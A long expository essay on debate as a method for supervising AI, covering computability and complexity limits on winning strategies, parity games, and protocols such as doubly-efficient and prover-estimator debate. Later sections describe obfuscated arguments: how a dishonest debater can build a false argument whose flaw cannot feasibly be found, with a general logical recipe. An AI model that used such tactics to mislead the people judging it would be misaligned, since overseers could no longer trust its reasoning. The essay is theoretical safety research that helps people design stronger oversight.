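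The debate always ends, because one of the trees has no endless path. If Alice has answered correctly, her tree has an endless path, and she can follow it until Bob gets stuck. If she has answered incorrectly, Bob's tree has the endless path, and he can follow it until she gets stuck. Every winning strategy therefore answers "is n in A?" correctly for every n. This is Blass's second theorem, which says that for every hyperarithmetical set, there is a debate with a computable judge that always stops, in which anyone who had a winning strategy could compute the set.

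His first theorem is that debates with such a judge never require more than this. Suppose we label every position "Alice" or "Bob" by backward induction.

Only one labelling obeys these rules, even though the debates have no common limit on length. If two such labellings differed at some position, they would differ at one of the next positions, then at one after that, and so on forever. The judge would never stop on the resulting transcript, which is impossible.

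We can now apply Kleene's theorem to any position. Suppose we label the chosen position "Alice" and then try to label all the others, one at a time. Whenever a position gets the label of the debater whose turn it is, we also write down a statement that preserves the label. We stop if anything we have written breaks one of the rules. The possible attempts form a tree, and the attempts that start with the label "Bob" form another. Only one complete labelling exists, so exactly one of the two trees has an endless path. The labelling is therefore hyperarithmetical. So is the winner's strategy of making the first statement, in some fixed order, that leads to a position with the winner's own label.

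Together, the two theorems imply that a truth-tracking protocol with a computable judge who always stops can settle a numbered list of questions exactly when the set of questions with the answer "yes" is hyperarithmetical. Alice defends "yes" and Bob defends "no". If the protocol is truth-tracking, the answer to a question is "yes" exactly when the opening position has the label "Alice", so the set is hyperarithmetical. Conversely, if the set is hyperarithmetical, we can have Alice climb the yes-tree for each question while Bob climbs the no-tree, and the truthful side will have a winning strategy.

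This parallels the PSPACE theorem.

| Judge | Alone | With evidence from one debater | With two perfect debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial time, short debates | Problems solvable in polynomial time | NP | PSPACE |
| Any program that always stops | Computable questions | Questions where every "yes" has a finite proof that a program can check | Hyperarithmetical questions |

In the first row, a program can carry out the winning strategy if it has enough time. In the second, there may be no such program, so we can't approach perfect play just by giving the debaters more computing power.

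### When the judge may never stop

Winning strategies can be even more complex if a debate can go on forever. Blass's third theorem uses a tree that a program can describe and that has endless paths, none of them hyperarithmetical. Alice has to climb this tree forever, and Bob wins if she ever steps outside it. Bob's statements don't matter. Alice can win by following an endless path, but a program could compute such a path from any winning strategy for her, so no winning strategy is hyperarithmetical.

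The judge can recognise an illegal step at once, but a bad choice may not show for a long time. Alice may enter a part of the tree where she can climb for a million steps but not forever. She faces this difficulty because she has to hold out forever to win, which makes her winning set closed in the terms used for Martin's theorem. Aguilera and Lubarsky (2023) note in *On Winning Strategies for Fσ Games* that a debater who can force a win at a finite stage, by contrast, always has a hyperarithmetical way of doing so.

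In *Universality of Infinite Chess*, Bolan and Tsevas (2026) showed that the same thing happens in chess on an infinite board with infinitely many pieces, where a game that never ends is a draw. They turn each position of an abstract game into a small cluster of chess pieces. Each player has one free bishop at a time, and chooses between statements by choosing how far to move the bishop along a diagonal. A player who reaches a cluster with no way out is checkmated.

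Their construction covers every game in which each win becomes certain after finitely many moves and every other play is a draw. Using Blass's third theorem, they obtain a position that a program can describe, where White has a computable strategy that beats every hyperarithmetical strategy for Black. But if Black may use any strategy, both players can force a draw.

Restricting debaters to computable strategies leaves the halting debate without a winner, but it can also change who wins. In the tree-climbing debate, Alice has a winning strategy, but each of her computable strategies eventually makes an illegal step. If only computable strategies count, Bob has the winning strategy, even though he never has to say anything relevant.

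### What a length cap changes

All these examples allow infinitely many statements at each turn. If the length of each statement is capped and the judge is a program that always stops, one side always has a computable winning strategy. By König's lemma, some number bounds the length of every debate. A program can find this bound by running the judge on all transcripts of one statement, then two, and so on, until every debate has ended. It can then use backward induction to find which side can win and how. The same program works for every question, so the debates can only settle computable questions.

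A cap also limits what the debaters can argue about. In the halting debate, Bob could name only finitely many programs. If Alice had to write numbers in ordinary digits, she could not name a step whose number had more digits than the cap allowed, so she might lose even though she knew exactly when the program halts.

A human judge's verdicts may not be computable. If the rules cap both the length and the number of statements, each question still has a finite table of winning replies, and a program can contain that table. But there may be no single program that can produce the right table for every question.

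Even when each debater has only a few legal statements, a winning strategy may be impossible for a program to follow if no program can list those statements. Suppose the question is whether a program p halts. Alice may say 0, meaning that p never halts, or name the exact step at which it halts. If she says 0, Bob may also say 0 or name the exact step, and he wins only if he can name it. Any other number is illegal and loses immediately. Each debater therefore has at most two legal statements, and the judge can check whether a given statement is legal. But if p never halts, a search for the second legal statement never ends. A program that won for Alice whenever she can win would solve the halting problem.

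Aguilera and Kouptchinsky (2025), in *Binary Choice Games and Arithmetical Comprehension*, study games of this kind, where moves are whole numbers and at most two are legal each turn. They ask which axiom is equivalent to determinacy, starting from a weak theory that guarantees little more than the existence of computable sets. The table compares their result with earlier ones for games that always end.

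| Moves at each turn | Number of moves | Axiom equivalent to determinacy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | No fixed limit | *Weak König's lemma*: every infinite tree of sequences of 0s and 1s has an endless path |
| At most two legal numbers | No fixed limit | *Arithmetical comprehension*: every set that can be defined by quantifying over whole numbers exists |
| Any number | Fixed, three or more | Arithmetical comprehension |
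| Any number | No fixed limit | *Arithmetical transfinite recursion*: such definitions can be repeated along any well-ordering |

Arithmetical comprehension corresponds roughly to the finite levels of oracles, and arithmetical transfinite recursion to the levels beyond them. Determinacy is therefore easier to prove when players have at most two legal moves than when the number of legal moves is unlimited, but harder than when every move is 0 or 1.

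A debate that can go on forever may have no computable winning strategy, even when every statement is a single bit. Suppose the judge asks Alice about every sentence of arithmetic, one after another, and she answers "true" or "false". Meanwhile, the judge works through all possible proofs. Alice loses if the judge ever finds a contradiction between her answers and the standard axioms of arithmetic. She can win by telling the truth. But Barkley Rosser's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no program can answer all the sentences without contradicting itself or the axioms, so any program Alice uses will lose at some finite stage.

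Alice can also win this debate with false answers, because some false sentences do not contradict the axioms. For example, she could say that the axioms are inconsistent and choose her later answers to fit. The judge would search forever without finding a contradiction.

The possible answers in this debate form a binary tree that has infinite paths but no computable ones. *Transfinite game values in infinite chess* (2013) uses such a tree to build a chess position that a program can describe. White wins from this position if both players must use computable strategies, but without that restriction either player can force a draw. *Transfinite game values in infinite games* (2021) does the same for draughts on an infinite board.

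With a cap, an oracle for the halting problem is enough to win such a debate. By König's lemma, Alice is in a losing position exactly when there is some number N such that Bob can force a win within N statements. A program can search for this N, so the position is lost exactly when the search halts. Alice can ask the oracle whether each possible statement would lead to a losing position, and choose one that doesn't. Blass's third theorem shows that without a cap, even hyperarithmetical oracles may not be enough.

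These arguments assume that both debaters hear everything. *Undecidable problems* mentions Robert Hearn's result that no program can decide in general who wins games between teams whose members have incomplete information, even if each game has only finitely many positions. Copies of a debater under cross-examination also form such a team. But if the rules limit the number and length of statements, as in the OpenAI experiments, a program can still try every combination of strategies.

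### Higher levels of the Borel hierarchy

Under endless rules, winning strategies generally become more complex as the verdict rule does, starting just above the open rules. Suppose the judge begins by favouring Bob and may change sides at most k times, and that the judge's last opinion decides the winner. Such rules form the *difference hierarchy*, with one level for each k. Le Roux (2014) shows in *Weihrauch degrees of finding equilibria in sequential games* that constructing a winning strategy becomes harder as the winning sets move up this hierarchy.

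For higher levels, logicians measure a strategy by when it appears in Gödel's *constructible hierarchy*, which builds sets in stages numbered by ordinals. Each stage adds the sets that can be defined from the previous one. The following results concern verdict rules that a program can describe.

For open rules, Alice's winning strategies appear before the first ordinal that no program can describe. Bob may need a more complex strategy, but he can always compute one with an oracle that tells whether a given computable tree has an endless path. For Σ₂ rules, such as the one under which Alice wins if the judge settles on her for good, Robert Solovay found the exact stage, σ, by which her strategies appear. Aguilera and Lubarsky proved that Bob's can be defined over a later stage, δ, and that this bound is the best possible for strategies that come with a certificate that they win. They left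 open whether every Σ₂ game has a winning strategy that appears before stage δ. One of them conjectures that it does, and the other that it doesn't.

*Higher Type ITTM-recursion and Determinacy of Infinite games* (Welch, 2026) describes the strategies for Σ₃ rules using an imaginary machine that can keep running after infinitely many steps. At that point, each memory cell contains 1 if it had been 1 from some step onwards, and 0 otherwise. The machine then continues, and it can also call other machines of the same kind as subroutines. If Alice has a winning strategy under a Σ₃ rule, one of these machines can compute such a strategy. The halting problem for these machines is equivalent to deciding which Σ₃ games Alice can win. Similarly, the halting problem for Kleene's earlier and weaker model of computation is equivalent to deciding which open games she can win.

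Every Borel rule that a program can describe has a winning strategy in the constructible hierarchy, because ZFC proves Martin's theorem and all the axioms of ZFC hold there. But Harvey Friedman showed that some analytic rules have no winning strategy anywhere in the hierarchy.

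## Winning strategies that are too costly to find

Even if a program can follow a winning strategy, finding the right statements may take longer than anyone can wait. The time this takes depends on the judge's memory and on how long the debate may last.

### Judges with a finite memory

A finite-state judge has a fixed number of internal states. Each statement comes from a finite list and moves the judge from one state to another. The verdict on an endless debate depends only on which states recur forever. J. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber proved in 1969 that in any such debate, one debater has a winning strategy that needs only finitely many states, and that an algorithm can construct it. So programs can win some endless debates. The judges in the examples with uncomputable winning strategies needed unlimited memory.

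We can find the strategy by turning the debate into a *parity game*, a finite graph of positions joined by arrows. Each position has a priority and belongs to the debater who speaks there. As before, Alice wins if the highest priority that recurs forever is even. If the judge already applies a rule of this form, a position only has to include the judge's state and whose turn it is. For other finite-state rules, it must also include the order in which the judge last visited the states, so ten states can become millions of positions.

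In the following example, each position's number is also its priority.

| Position | Objection under discussion | Who speaks | Possible next positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A minor one to Alice's case | Alice | 1 or 2 |
| 2 | A moderate one to Bob's case | Bob | 1 or 3 |
| 3 | A serious one to Alice's case | Alice | 2 or 4 |
| 4 | A very serious one to Bob's case | Bob | 1 or 3 |

Alice can win from every position by always moving from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4. If position 3 recurs forever, so does 4, which has a higher priority. Otherwise, the debate eventually alternates between 1 and 2, and the highest recurring priority is 2.

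She needs both moves. If she always stays at 1, Bob wins by steering the debate there. If she always moves from 3 to 2, Bob can keep returning to 3. In both cases she loses even though she could have won from every position the debate reached.

Alice's strategy depends only on the current position, not on how the debate got there. Such a strategy is called *positional*, and the winner of a parity game always has a winning strategy of this kind. Alice has only four positional strategies in the example, so we could try them all. If she had 300 positions of her own and two options at each, she would have 2³⁰⁰ positional strategies, which is too many to try.

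Given a winning strategy for Alice, we can confirm in polynomial time that it wins, so "does Alice win?" is in NP. Bob also has a positional strategy whenever he can win, so "does Bob win?" is in NP too. This puts the original problem in *coNP*, the class of problems in which every "no" has a proof checkable in polynomial time. Every problem in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, is in both NP and coNP. Few natural problems are known to be in both but not known to be in P.

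### Faster algorithms for parity games

In 2017, Cristian Calude and four colleagues found the algorithm described in *Deciding Parity Games in Quasi-Polynomial Time*. A *quasi-polynomial* running time is n, the size of the problem, raised to an exponent that may grow with n, but only about as fast as a power of its logarithm. For n = 1,024, n to the power log₂ n has 31 digits, while 2ⁿ has 309.

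The algorithm looks for a chain of more than n moments in the debate, where n is the number of positions, such that the highest priority between each moment and the next is even. Such a chain must contain some position twice, so the debate has gone round a loop whose highest priority is even.

The algorithm keeps a scorecard instead of the whole chain, which would take too much memory to store. The scorecard has one entry for each power of two up to just above n. Each entry is either blank or contains a single priority, which means that there is a chain whose length is that power of two. Short chains combine into longer ones, much as digits carry in binary addition. Alice wins the new game if the last entry fills. This is an open rule, so we can find the winner by labelling positions backwards from those where she has already won. Martin's auxiliary games also make the winner certain at a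 finite stage, but they need far larger sets, whereas the number of possible scorecards here is only quasi-polynomial.

E. Allen Emerson and Charanjit Jutla asked in 1991 whether a polynomial algorithm for parity games exists. In November 2025, *Attractors Is All You Need* (van der Heijden, 2025) announced one that takes about n²(n + m) steps on a graph with n positions and m arrows. The algorithm repeatedly finds a region where one player is sure to win and removes it from the graph. Nobody seems to have published a confirmation or a refutation. In October 2026, *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (2026) still mentioned only quasi-polynomial algorithms for parity games.

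Another approach uses *mean-payoff games*, in which Alice receives a payment, possibly negative, at each position and wins if her long-run average is at least zero. To convert a parity game with n positions, we replace each priority p with the payment (−n)ᵖ. The payments in the example are then −4, 16, −64 and 256. Bob wins a loop through positions 2 and 3, which averages −24, and Alice wins a loop through 3 and 4, which averages 96.

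*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results produced by an unreleased OpenAI model, lists quasi-polynomial algorithms for mean-payoff games. In November 2026, *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (2026) announced a polynomial algorithm for games in which the next move is random at a fixed number of positions. If that number can be zero, the result covers ordinary mean-payoff games and therefore parity games. The answer to the 1991 question would then be yes even if van der Heijden's proof fails.

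These are worst-case bounds. Strategy iteration, which starts with any strategy and keeps improving it, is usually fast in practice. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) helps explain why by proving that a variant of strategy iteration takes polynomial time on average if we slightly change the payoffs at random.

The computation needed in all these cases depends on the number of positions, which can be enormous. A judge with 100 bits of memory may have 2¹⁰⁰ states, too many for any algorithm that has to visit each one.

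### Debates of polynomial length

Suppose that the number of statements and their length are polynomial in the length of the question, and that the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm. Backward induction then needs little memory, because it can go through the transcripts one at a time, storing only the current one and a provisional result for each of its statements. But it may still take far too long. A debate of 100 single-bit statements has 2¹⁰⁰ transcripts, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years.

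Deciding who wins such debates is *PSPACE-complete*. This means that the problem is in PSPACE and that every other problem in PSPACE can be translated into it in polynomial time. The translation comes from the theorem of Irving and colleagues. A fast method for deciding the winner of every such debate would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly.

The standard example is a debate about a logical formula. Alice and Bob take turns setting its variables to true or false, and Alice wins if the formula is then true. Żyndul (2026) turns this into a game with payments in which Alice and Bob move a token around a graph until it first returns to an earlier position. For each variable, the token passes through either a "true" position or a "false" one. Bob then picks a clause of the formula, such as "x or not y or z", and Alice picks one of its three terms. If the term is true, the token returns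 to an earlier position and the game ends with a total payment of 0, which is enough for Alice to win. If the term is false, the token follows one more arrow, which costs her 1, and she loses. Bob can therefore win exactly when some clause is false.

The verdict in Żyndul's game depends on every payment made during play. If only the payments in the final loop counted, deciding the winner would be in both NP and coNP. A small change in the verdict rule can therefore greatly change how hard it is to decide the winner.

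Nobody has proved that PSPACE-complete problems take more than polynomial time. P is contained in NP, which is contained in PSPACE, so a proof that P = PSPACE would also show that P = NP. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (3 December 2026) described P versus NP as the biggest open problem in mathematics. A proof that P ≠ PSPACE might be easier to find than a proof that P ≠ NP, but nobody seems to have found one.

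AI systems settled several related questions that autumn. Aaronson reported in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that they proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis implied that deciding whether some setting of the variables makes a formula true takes exponential time, even with only three terms per clause. Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP fell from 97 to 95 per cent after the refutation and rose to 96 per cent after the proof. So the usual expectation that PSPACE-complete problems are infeasible has survived, though it remains unproved.

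### How large a winning strategy has to be

In a debate with finitely many transcripts, a table of all the right replies may be far too large to store, but a much shorter program might produce the same replies. We can show that short programs are probably not always enough.

Suppose that whenever Alice can win a debate of polynomial length, she has a winning strategy of *polynomial size*, meaning a program of polynomial length that produces each of her statements in polynomial time. The program can differ between questions, and nobody has to know how to find it.

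Let S be such a program and let y be the list of everything Bob says. Together they determine a transcript, T(S, y). Alice can then win the debate about question q exactly when

∃S ∀y H(q, T(S, y)) = 1,

where H is the judge. In words, there is a program that wins whatever Bob says. Both S and y have polynomial length, and an algorithm can work out the transcript in polynomial time by running S at each of Alice's turns.

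The original condition for Alice to win alternated between "there is" and "for all" once per statement. This one has a single "there is" followed by a single "for all". Problems of this form make up the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, in which each level allows a fixed number of alternations. Deciding who wins is PSPACE-complete, so every problem in PSPACE would belong to the second level, and the hierarchy would *collapse*, meaning that all its higher levels would equal the second.

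Richard Karp and Richard Lipton published arguments of this kind in 1980. Most complexity theorists expect the hierarchy not to collapse. If they are right, for any polynomial limit on program size, there are debates that Alice can win but that no program within the limit can win for her. A neural network is also a program, so making one large enough to play perfectly may be infeasible even for someone who knows which replies it should give.

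If P = PSPACE, by contrast, the debater with a winning strategy can always find a winning next statement in polynomial time. The debater builds the statement one symbol at a time, checking after each symbol whether the statement can still be completed into a winning one.

### Debates with no practical limit on length

A debate can also be very long without requiring much memory. For example, the debaters could share a single page and rewrite it as often as they like, while the judge looks only at what is currently on it.

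Suppose Alice claims that a program outputs "yes" after 2ᵐ steps. The program may use about 2ᵐ memory cells, so she can't state its memory contents halfway through, as she could in the PSPACE debate. Instead, she claims that a particular cell contains a particular symbol at the last step. In a simple model of a computer, that symbol depends only on what the cell and its two neighbours contained one step earlier. Alice states what those three cells contained, and the judge checks that her answers fit her claim. Bob then disputes one of the three, and they repeat the process for that cell.

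After 2ᵐ rounds they reach the start of the computation, where the judge can look up the disputed symbol in the program's input. If Alice's first claim was false, then in every round at least one of her three answers is false, so Bob can win by always disputing a false one. If it was true, she can win by answering truthfully. The page only has to hold a cell number, a step number, and a few symbols, but with m = 100 the debate lasts 2¹⁰⁰ rounds.

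Deciding who wins debates of this kind is *EXPTIME-complete*. The cell-by-cell debate can represent any problem in EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in time 2 to the power of some polynomial in the question's length. Conversely, a page of polynomial size has at most exponentially many possible contents, so an algorithm can label them all in exponential time. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess, generalised to boards of any size, is also EXPTIME-complete.

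In this case we don't need an unproved assumption to show that a polynomial-time algorithm is impossible. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that some problems solvable in exponential time are not solvable in polynomial time. Their proof resembles Turing's argument about halting. An exponential-time program can take the text of any polynomial-time program as input, simulate that program on the same text, and output the opposite answer, so no polynomial-time program can match it on every input.

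This shows that finding out who wins takes a lot of computation, but not that choosing winning statements does. To show that as well, we can let Bob choose the computation and let Alice decide whether to defend "yes" or "no". As in the halting debate, Alice can beat perfect play only if her first statement is correct. Every winning strategy for Alice therefore solves an EXPTIME-complete problem, so no polynomial-time program can follow one.

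### Knowing who wins without knowing how

Sometimes it is easy to tell which player has a winning strategy but hard to find the strategy. The classic example is Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped grid of hexagons. Alice, who goes first, tries to connect the top and bottom edges, and Bob tries to connect the left and right. Once the board is full, exactly one of them has succeeded, so by Zermelo's theorem one player has a winning strategy.

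John Nash argued that Alice must be the one with a winning strategy. Suppose Bob had one. Alice could place her first stone anywhere, then pretend that the stone wasn't there and that she was the second player, and follow a mirror image of Bob's strategy. If the strategy required a move where she already had a stone, she could play anywhere else. An extra stone never hurts its owner in Hex, so she would win. This contradicts the assumption that Bob's strategy beats every opponent, so he cannot have a winning strategy.

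The argument doesn't give Alice any useful moves. On a 3 × 3 board, she can win by starting in the centre. Either of two neighbouring cells then connects her stone to the top edge, and either of two others connects it to the bottom, so whenever Bob takes one of a pair, she takes the other. There is no such simple strategy for large boards. Stefan Reisch proved in 1981 that deciding who wins from an arbitrary Hex position is PSPACE-complete. This doesn't prove that winning from an empty board is equally hard, because Alice may be able to avoid the hardest positions.

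We can't usually apply Nash's argument to debates, because an extra statement can hurt the debater who makes it. But even in a very short debate, it can be easier to tell who can win than to find out how. Suppose Bob names a whole number, and Alice wins if she can write it as a product of two smaller ones. In 2002, Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a polynomial-time method to tell whether such a product exists. The method doesn't find the factors, and the RSA encryption system relies on the assumption that finding them is much harder.

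In a debate of fixed length, a debater who knows which positions are winning can win from any of them by always moving to another winning position. This may not work in an endless debate. In the example with four positions, Alice can win from all of them, so knowing this doesn't help her choose between moves. *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (2026) shows that even if we know the best average payoff each player can guarantee from every position, finding a strategy that achieves it can be as hard as solving the game from scratch.

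A method that could determine the winner of *every* parity game would be more useful. We could remove one of Alice's arrows and use the method to check whether she can still win. If she can, we leave the arrow out; otherwise we put it back. Once we have tried all her arrows, the ones that remain give her a winning strategy.

### Does the equilibrium matter if nobody can reach it?

The PSPACE theorem describes perfect debaters, but real ones have limited computing power. Evan Hubinger's 2020 post *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* compared debate with other proposals for supervising AI by which problems each could solve with optimal models. Hubinger treated the human as a polynomial-time algorithm and put no limit on the models' computing power. Under these assumptions, optimal debaters can correctly solve every problem in PSPACE, even if no human could verify the answers.

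One commenter replied with an argument that has three premises:

1. We can't build physical machines that solve problems outside P.
2. At equilibrium, debate and similar proposals would solve problems outside P.
3. The existing arguments that these proposals are safe are about their equilibrium.

The first two premises imply that no machine we can build will behave as the equilibrium requires. Together with the third, they imply that the existing arguments don't show that the systems training would produce are safe. The commenter noted that this assumes P does not contain PSPACE.

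Hubinger agreed with the main point, that arguments about the equilibrium don't necessarily carry over to real models, but did not think this was necessarily bad news for the proposals. Hubinger took this to mean that they needed guarantees that also hold away from equilibrium.

The first premise is too strong if taken literally. As others pointed out in the discussion, complexity classes describe how the computing resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, and an ordinary computer can solve small cases of problems outside P. Conversely, a person can't multiply a trillion numbers, although multiplication is in P. A more defensible premise is that no machine can solve *all* cases of such a problem with a practical amount of computing resources. The argument then shows only that debaters will fall short of equilibrium on some questions. They may be able to play perfectly on others,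 as they can in Hex on a 3 × 3 board.

Another commenter thought it still useful to know what optimal models would do, and compared this to trusting a learning algorithm more if it provably reaches the best policy given unlimited data and computing power. The guarantee is less useful if it weakens quickly as the debaters get worse, and in a long debate it can weaken very quickly. Suppose Alice defends a false total in the 330-round prime-counting debate, and in each round puts her error in only one half of the range. If Bob disputes the correct half even once, she can tell the truth from then on and win. If Bob has an independent 99 per cent chance of finding the false half in each round, he wins only 3.6 per cent of these debates. To win 90 per cent of them, his chance of choosing wrongly in each round must be no more than about 1 in 3,000.

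## Debaters with limited computation

Limited computing power can hurt the debater defending the truth more than the opponent, because a false argument can take little computation to make and far more to refute. The debater defending the truth may therefore lose even when a winning strategy exists in theory.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* calls it tempting to conclude from the PSPACE theorem that people could supervise models that solve PSPACE problems. The judge does have little to do if the debaters have unlimited computing power. Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about the output of a circuit with about a million logic gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads the gate's 20-bit number and Alice's values for the gate and its two inputs, 23 bits in all. Brown-Cohen, Irving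 and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, prove that every problem that debates of polynomial length can settle can be settled by one in which the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

Bob has to find the faulty gate so that the judge doesn't have to. He can recheck a million gates, but not 2¹⁰⁰.

### Arguments that hide their flaw

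Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) described the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. An obfuscated argument reaches a false conclusion through many steps, only a few of which are wrong. Both debaters may know that the conclusion is false, but neither can feasibly find a wrong step.

The simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two unknown primes. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. Both debaters can run a fast test that proves her wrong but doesn't reveal the factors. The smaller factor must lie below the number's square root, so Alice splits the numbers from 2 to the square root into two ranges and says that neither contains a factor. One of these claims is false, and Bob has to dispute that one. Alice then splits the disputed range in two, and so on for about 1,000 rounds. If Bob could choose correctly every time, he would find the factor.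 If he guesses in each round, he is about as likely to win as to guess the factor outright.

The same halving procedure worked in the prime-counting debate only because Bob could always tell which half was wrong.

Bob has a winning strategy in the debate about RSA-2048, and a short, fast program can carry it out. The program contains the smaller factor and always disputes the range that includes it. Nobody knows how to find this program with a feasible amount of computation. The truthful side therefore needs a winning strategy that is feasible to find, as well as small and quick to run.

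Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would defeat debate, because its dishonest argument looks so different from an honest one. Bob can prove that his primality test works, and he may be able to persuade the judge that an error in a short proof would be much easier to find than a factor. Alice can still answer his proof the same way he answers her argument, by saying that some step must be wrong although she doesn't know which. Any step the judge checks will be correct if it comes from Bob's proof, and almost always correct if it comes from Alice's argument.

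They also give a recipe in formal logic that works for any false claim F. Alice picks a statement A that both debaters think is equally likely to be true or false. She then claims "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second claim is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second counts as true. Bob disputes one of these claims, P. Alice picks another uncertain statement B and claims "if B, then P" and "if (if B, then P), then P". If P is true, both new claims are true, and Bob can no longer find a false one. If P is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on B. After 20 rounds, the false claim could be in about a million places, but Alice has needed only 20 uncertain statements.

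### Debates about physics

Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem in experiments where people debated physics questions in front of human judges. The team hired judges who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong, because the debates were meant to be about questions the judges couldn't answer themselves. New rules such as cross-examination had dealt with evasive and ambiguous answers, but the team found no rule that dealt with obfuscated arguments.

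As far as the researchers could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. At each step, the debater picks a sub-claim that would probably be true if the dishonest answer were right and has about an even chance of being true otherwise. After many steps, the debater either is defending something true or has enough false assumptions to prove almost anything.

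The honest arguments were also long, and many of their steps had to be right for the conclusion to hold. Two of them contained about 30 claims each when the debaters had spelled out less than half of each argument. The debaters' probabilities for the claims at the ends of the branches differed by at most about four percentage points, and the judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent confident to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano think this is probably more confidence than a judge can be expected to have.

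This is evidence that obfuscated arguments arise without cryptography, but we can't infer from it how often they would succeed. Nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The tactic was also less clearly useful in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater has simpler tricks.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, we can trust their conclusions only on problems in *MA*, the version of NP in which the algorithm checking the proof may use randomness. In practice, they expected to trust only arguments in which random checking would find a flaw if the conclusion were false. Such an argument must be either short enough to check in full or robust enough that its conclusion is false only if many of its steps are false.

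### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* deals with arguments short enough to write out. The debate is about the output of a T-step computation, where T is polynomial in the length of the question. Some steps consult a human-judgement oracle, which is human judgement treated as a black box that answers simple questions. In the simplest version, people always give the same answer to the same question. Suppose Alice claims that the output is "yes".

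1. Alice writes out every step of the computation.
2. Bob names a step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads only that step and the earlier results it uses, and checks it, asking a person if necessary.

If Alice is right, she can win by running the computation once and writing it out. If she is wrong, Bob can win by running it himself and comparing it with what she wrote. Each needs time proportional to about T log T, and the judge asks people a constant number of questions, however large T is. The honest side wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power, so it has a winning strategy in the full sense, and a single feasible program can carry out that strategy for every question.

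Alice can no longer use the trick with RSA-2048. To argue that no number up to its square root is a factor, she would have to write out more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. She could instead write out a run of a fast primality test, but Bob could run the same test and find the step she had changed.

The protocol also works if Alice proposes a solution and argues for it, provided people could check the whole argument given enough time. This covers the problems in NP, with the checking algorithm allowed to consult people.

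People don't always agree, so a second version treats each human answer as random. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She excludes a study for a clear flaw in its methods and predicts that three-quarters of people would agree about the flaw. If Bob disputes this prediction, the judge asks human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters.

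The debaters also need a fair way to draw random results, or Alice could claim that 1,000 coin tosses had all come up heads, as in the earlier example. For each draw, each debater names a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. The result is uniformly random if at least one debater chose at random.

This version requires that, for some number K, shifting the probabilities of the human answers by at most δ shifts the probability that the computation outputs "yes" by at most Kδ. Settling a dispute then takes a number of human judgements proportional to K², regardless of T. With the constants in the paper's proof, a single dispute takes about 20 million judgements even if K is 1, though a practical version could presumably use far fewer. The honest side wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate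 can raise this probability.

Both versions assume that the debaters can predict human judgement accurately at every step. Neither fulfils the original hope for debate, which was to settle an enormous argument by following one line through it. A programmer, for example, would have to explain in advance why every piece of the code works, instead of answering the one objection a reviewer raises.

### Betting on probabilities

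The other option is to explore only part of a large argument but require the argument to be robust. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Bob estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true and no longer has to say which one is wrong. Alice bets against his estimates.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is "yes".
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q sub-claims.
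3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. The judge draws one combination at random using these probabilities, and works out whether it would make the original claim true. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks a sub-claim, and they return to step 2. In the last round, human judgement replaces the random draw.

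Suppose Alice again claims that RSA-2048 is prime, and Bob gives this probability 0. Alice splits the possible factors into ten ranges that are equally likely to contain the smaller factor, as far as either debater can tell. Bob says exactly one range contains it, with probability 0.1 for each. This is consistent with his first estimate, because Alice's claim is false under every combination he allows. If he treated the ten ranges as independent, he would imply a 35 per cent chance that none contained a factor, and Alice could exploit the inconsistency.

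Each range now has a 0.9 probability of containing no factor. If Alice picks one and bets that this probability is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the rest of the time, so on average she gains nothing. She could profit only if she knew where the factor was. The proof therefore lets Bob run Alice's strategy as a subroutine, so he can work out anything she could.

If Alice's answer is true, Bob must not be able to win by slightly doubting many sub-claims. The argument therefore has to be *ρ-stable*, meaning that if the truth value of each sub-claim changes at random with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose ρ is 4 and Bob's probability for a true claim is too low by 0.4. Either his probabilities for the sub-claims are inconsistent with this estimate, in which case Alice can gain at once, or at least one of them is off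 by 0.1 or more. Alice picks that one. The next round counts four times as much, so an error of 0.1 there gains her as much as an error of 0.4 now. If Bob never corrects himself, human judgement exposes the error in the last round.

After d levels of splitting, an honest Alice can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any Bob if her decomposition is ρ-stable and she can answer every sub-claim in it. If Alice is dishonest, then even when her argument is unstable, some Bob keeps her average payoff to at most 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin η.

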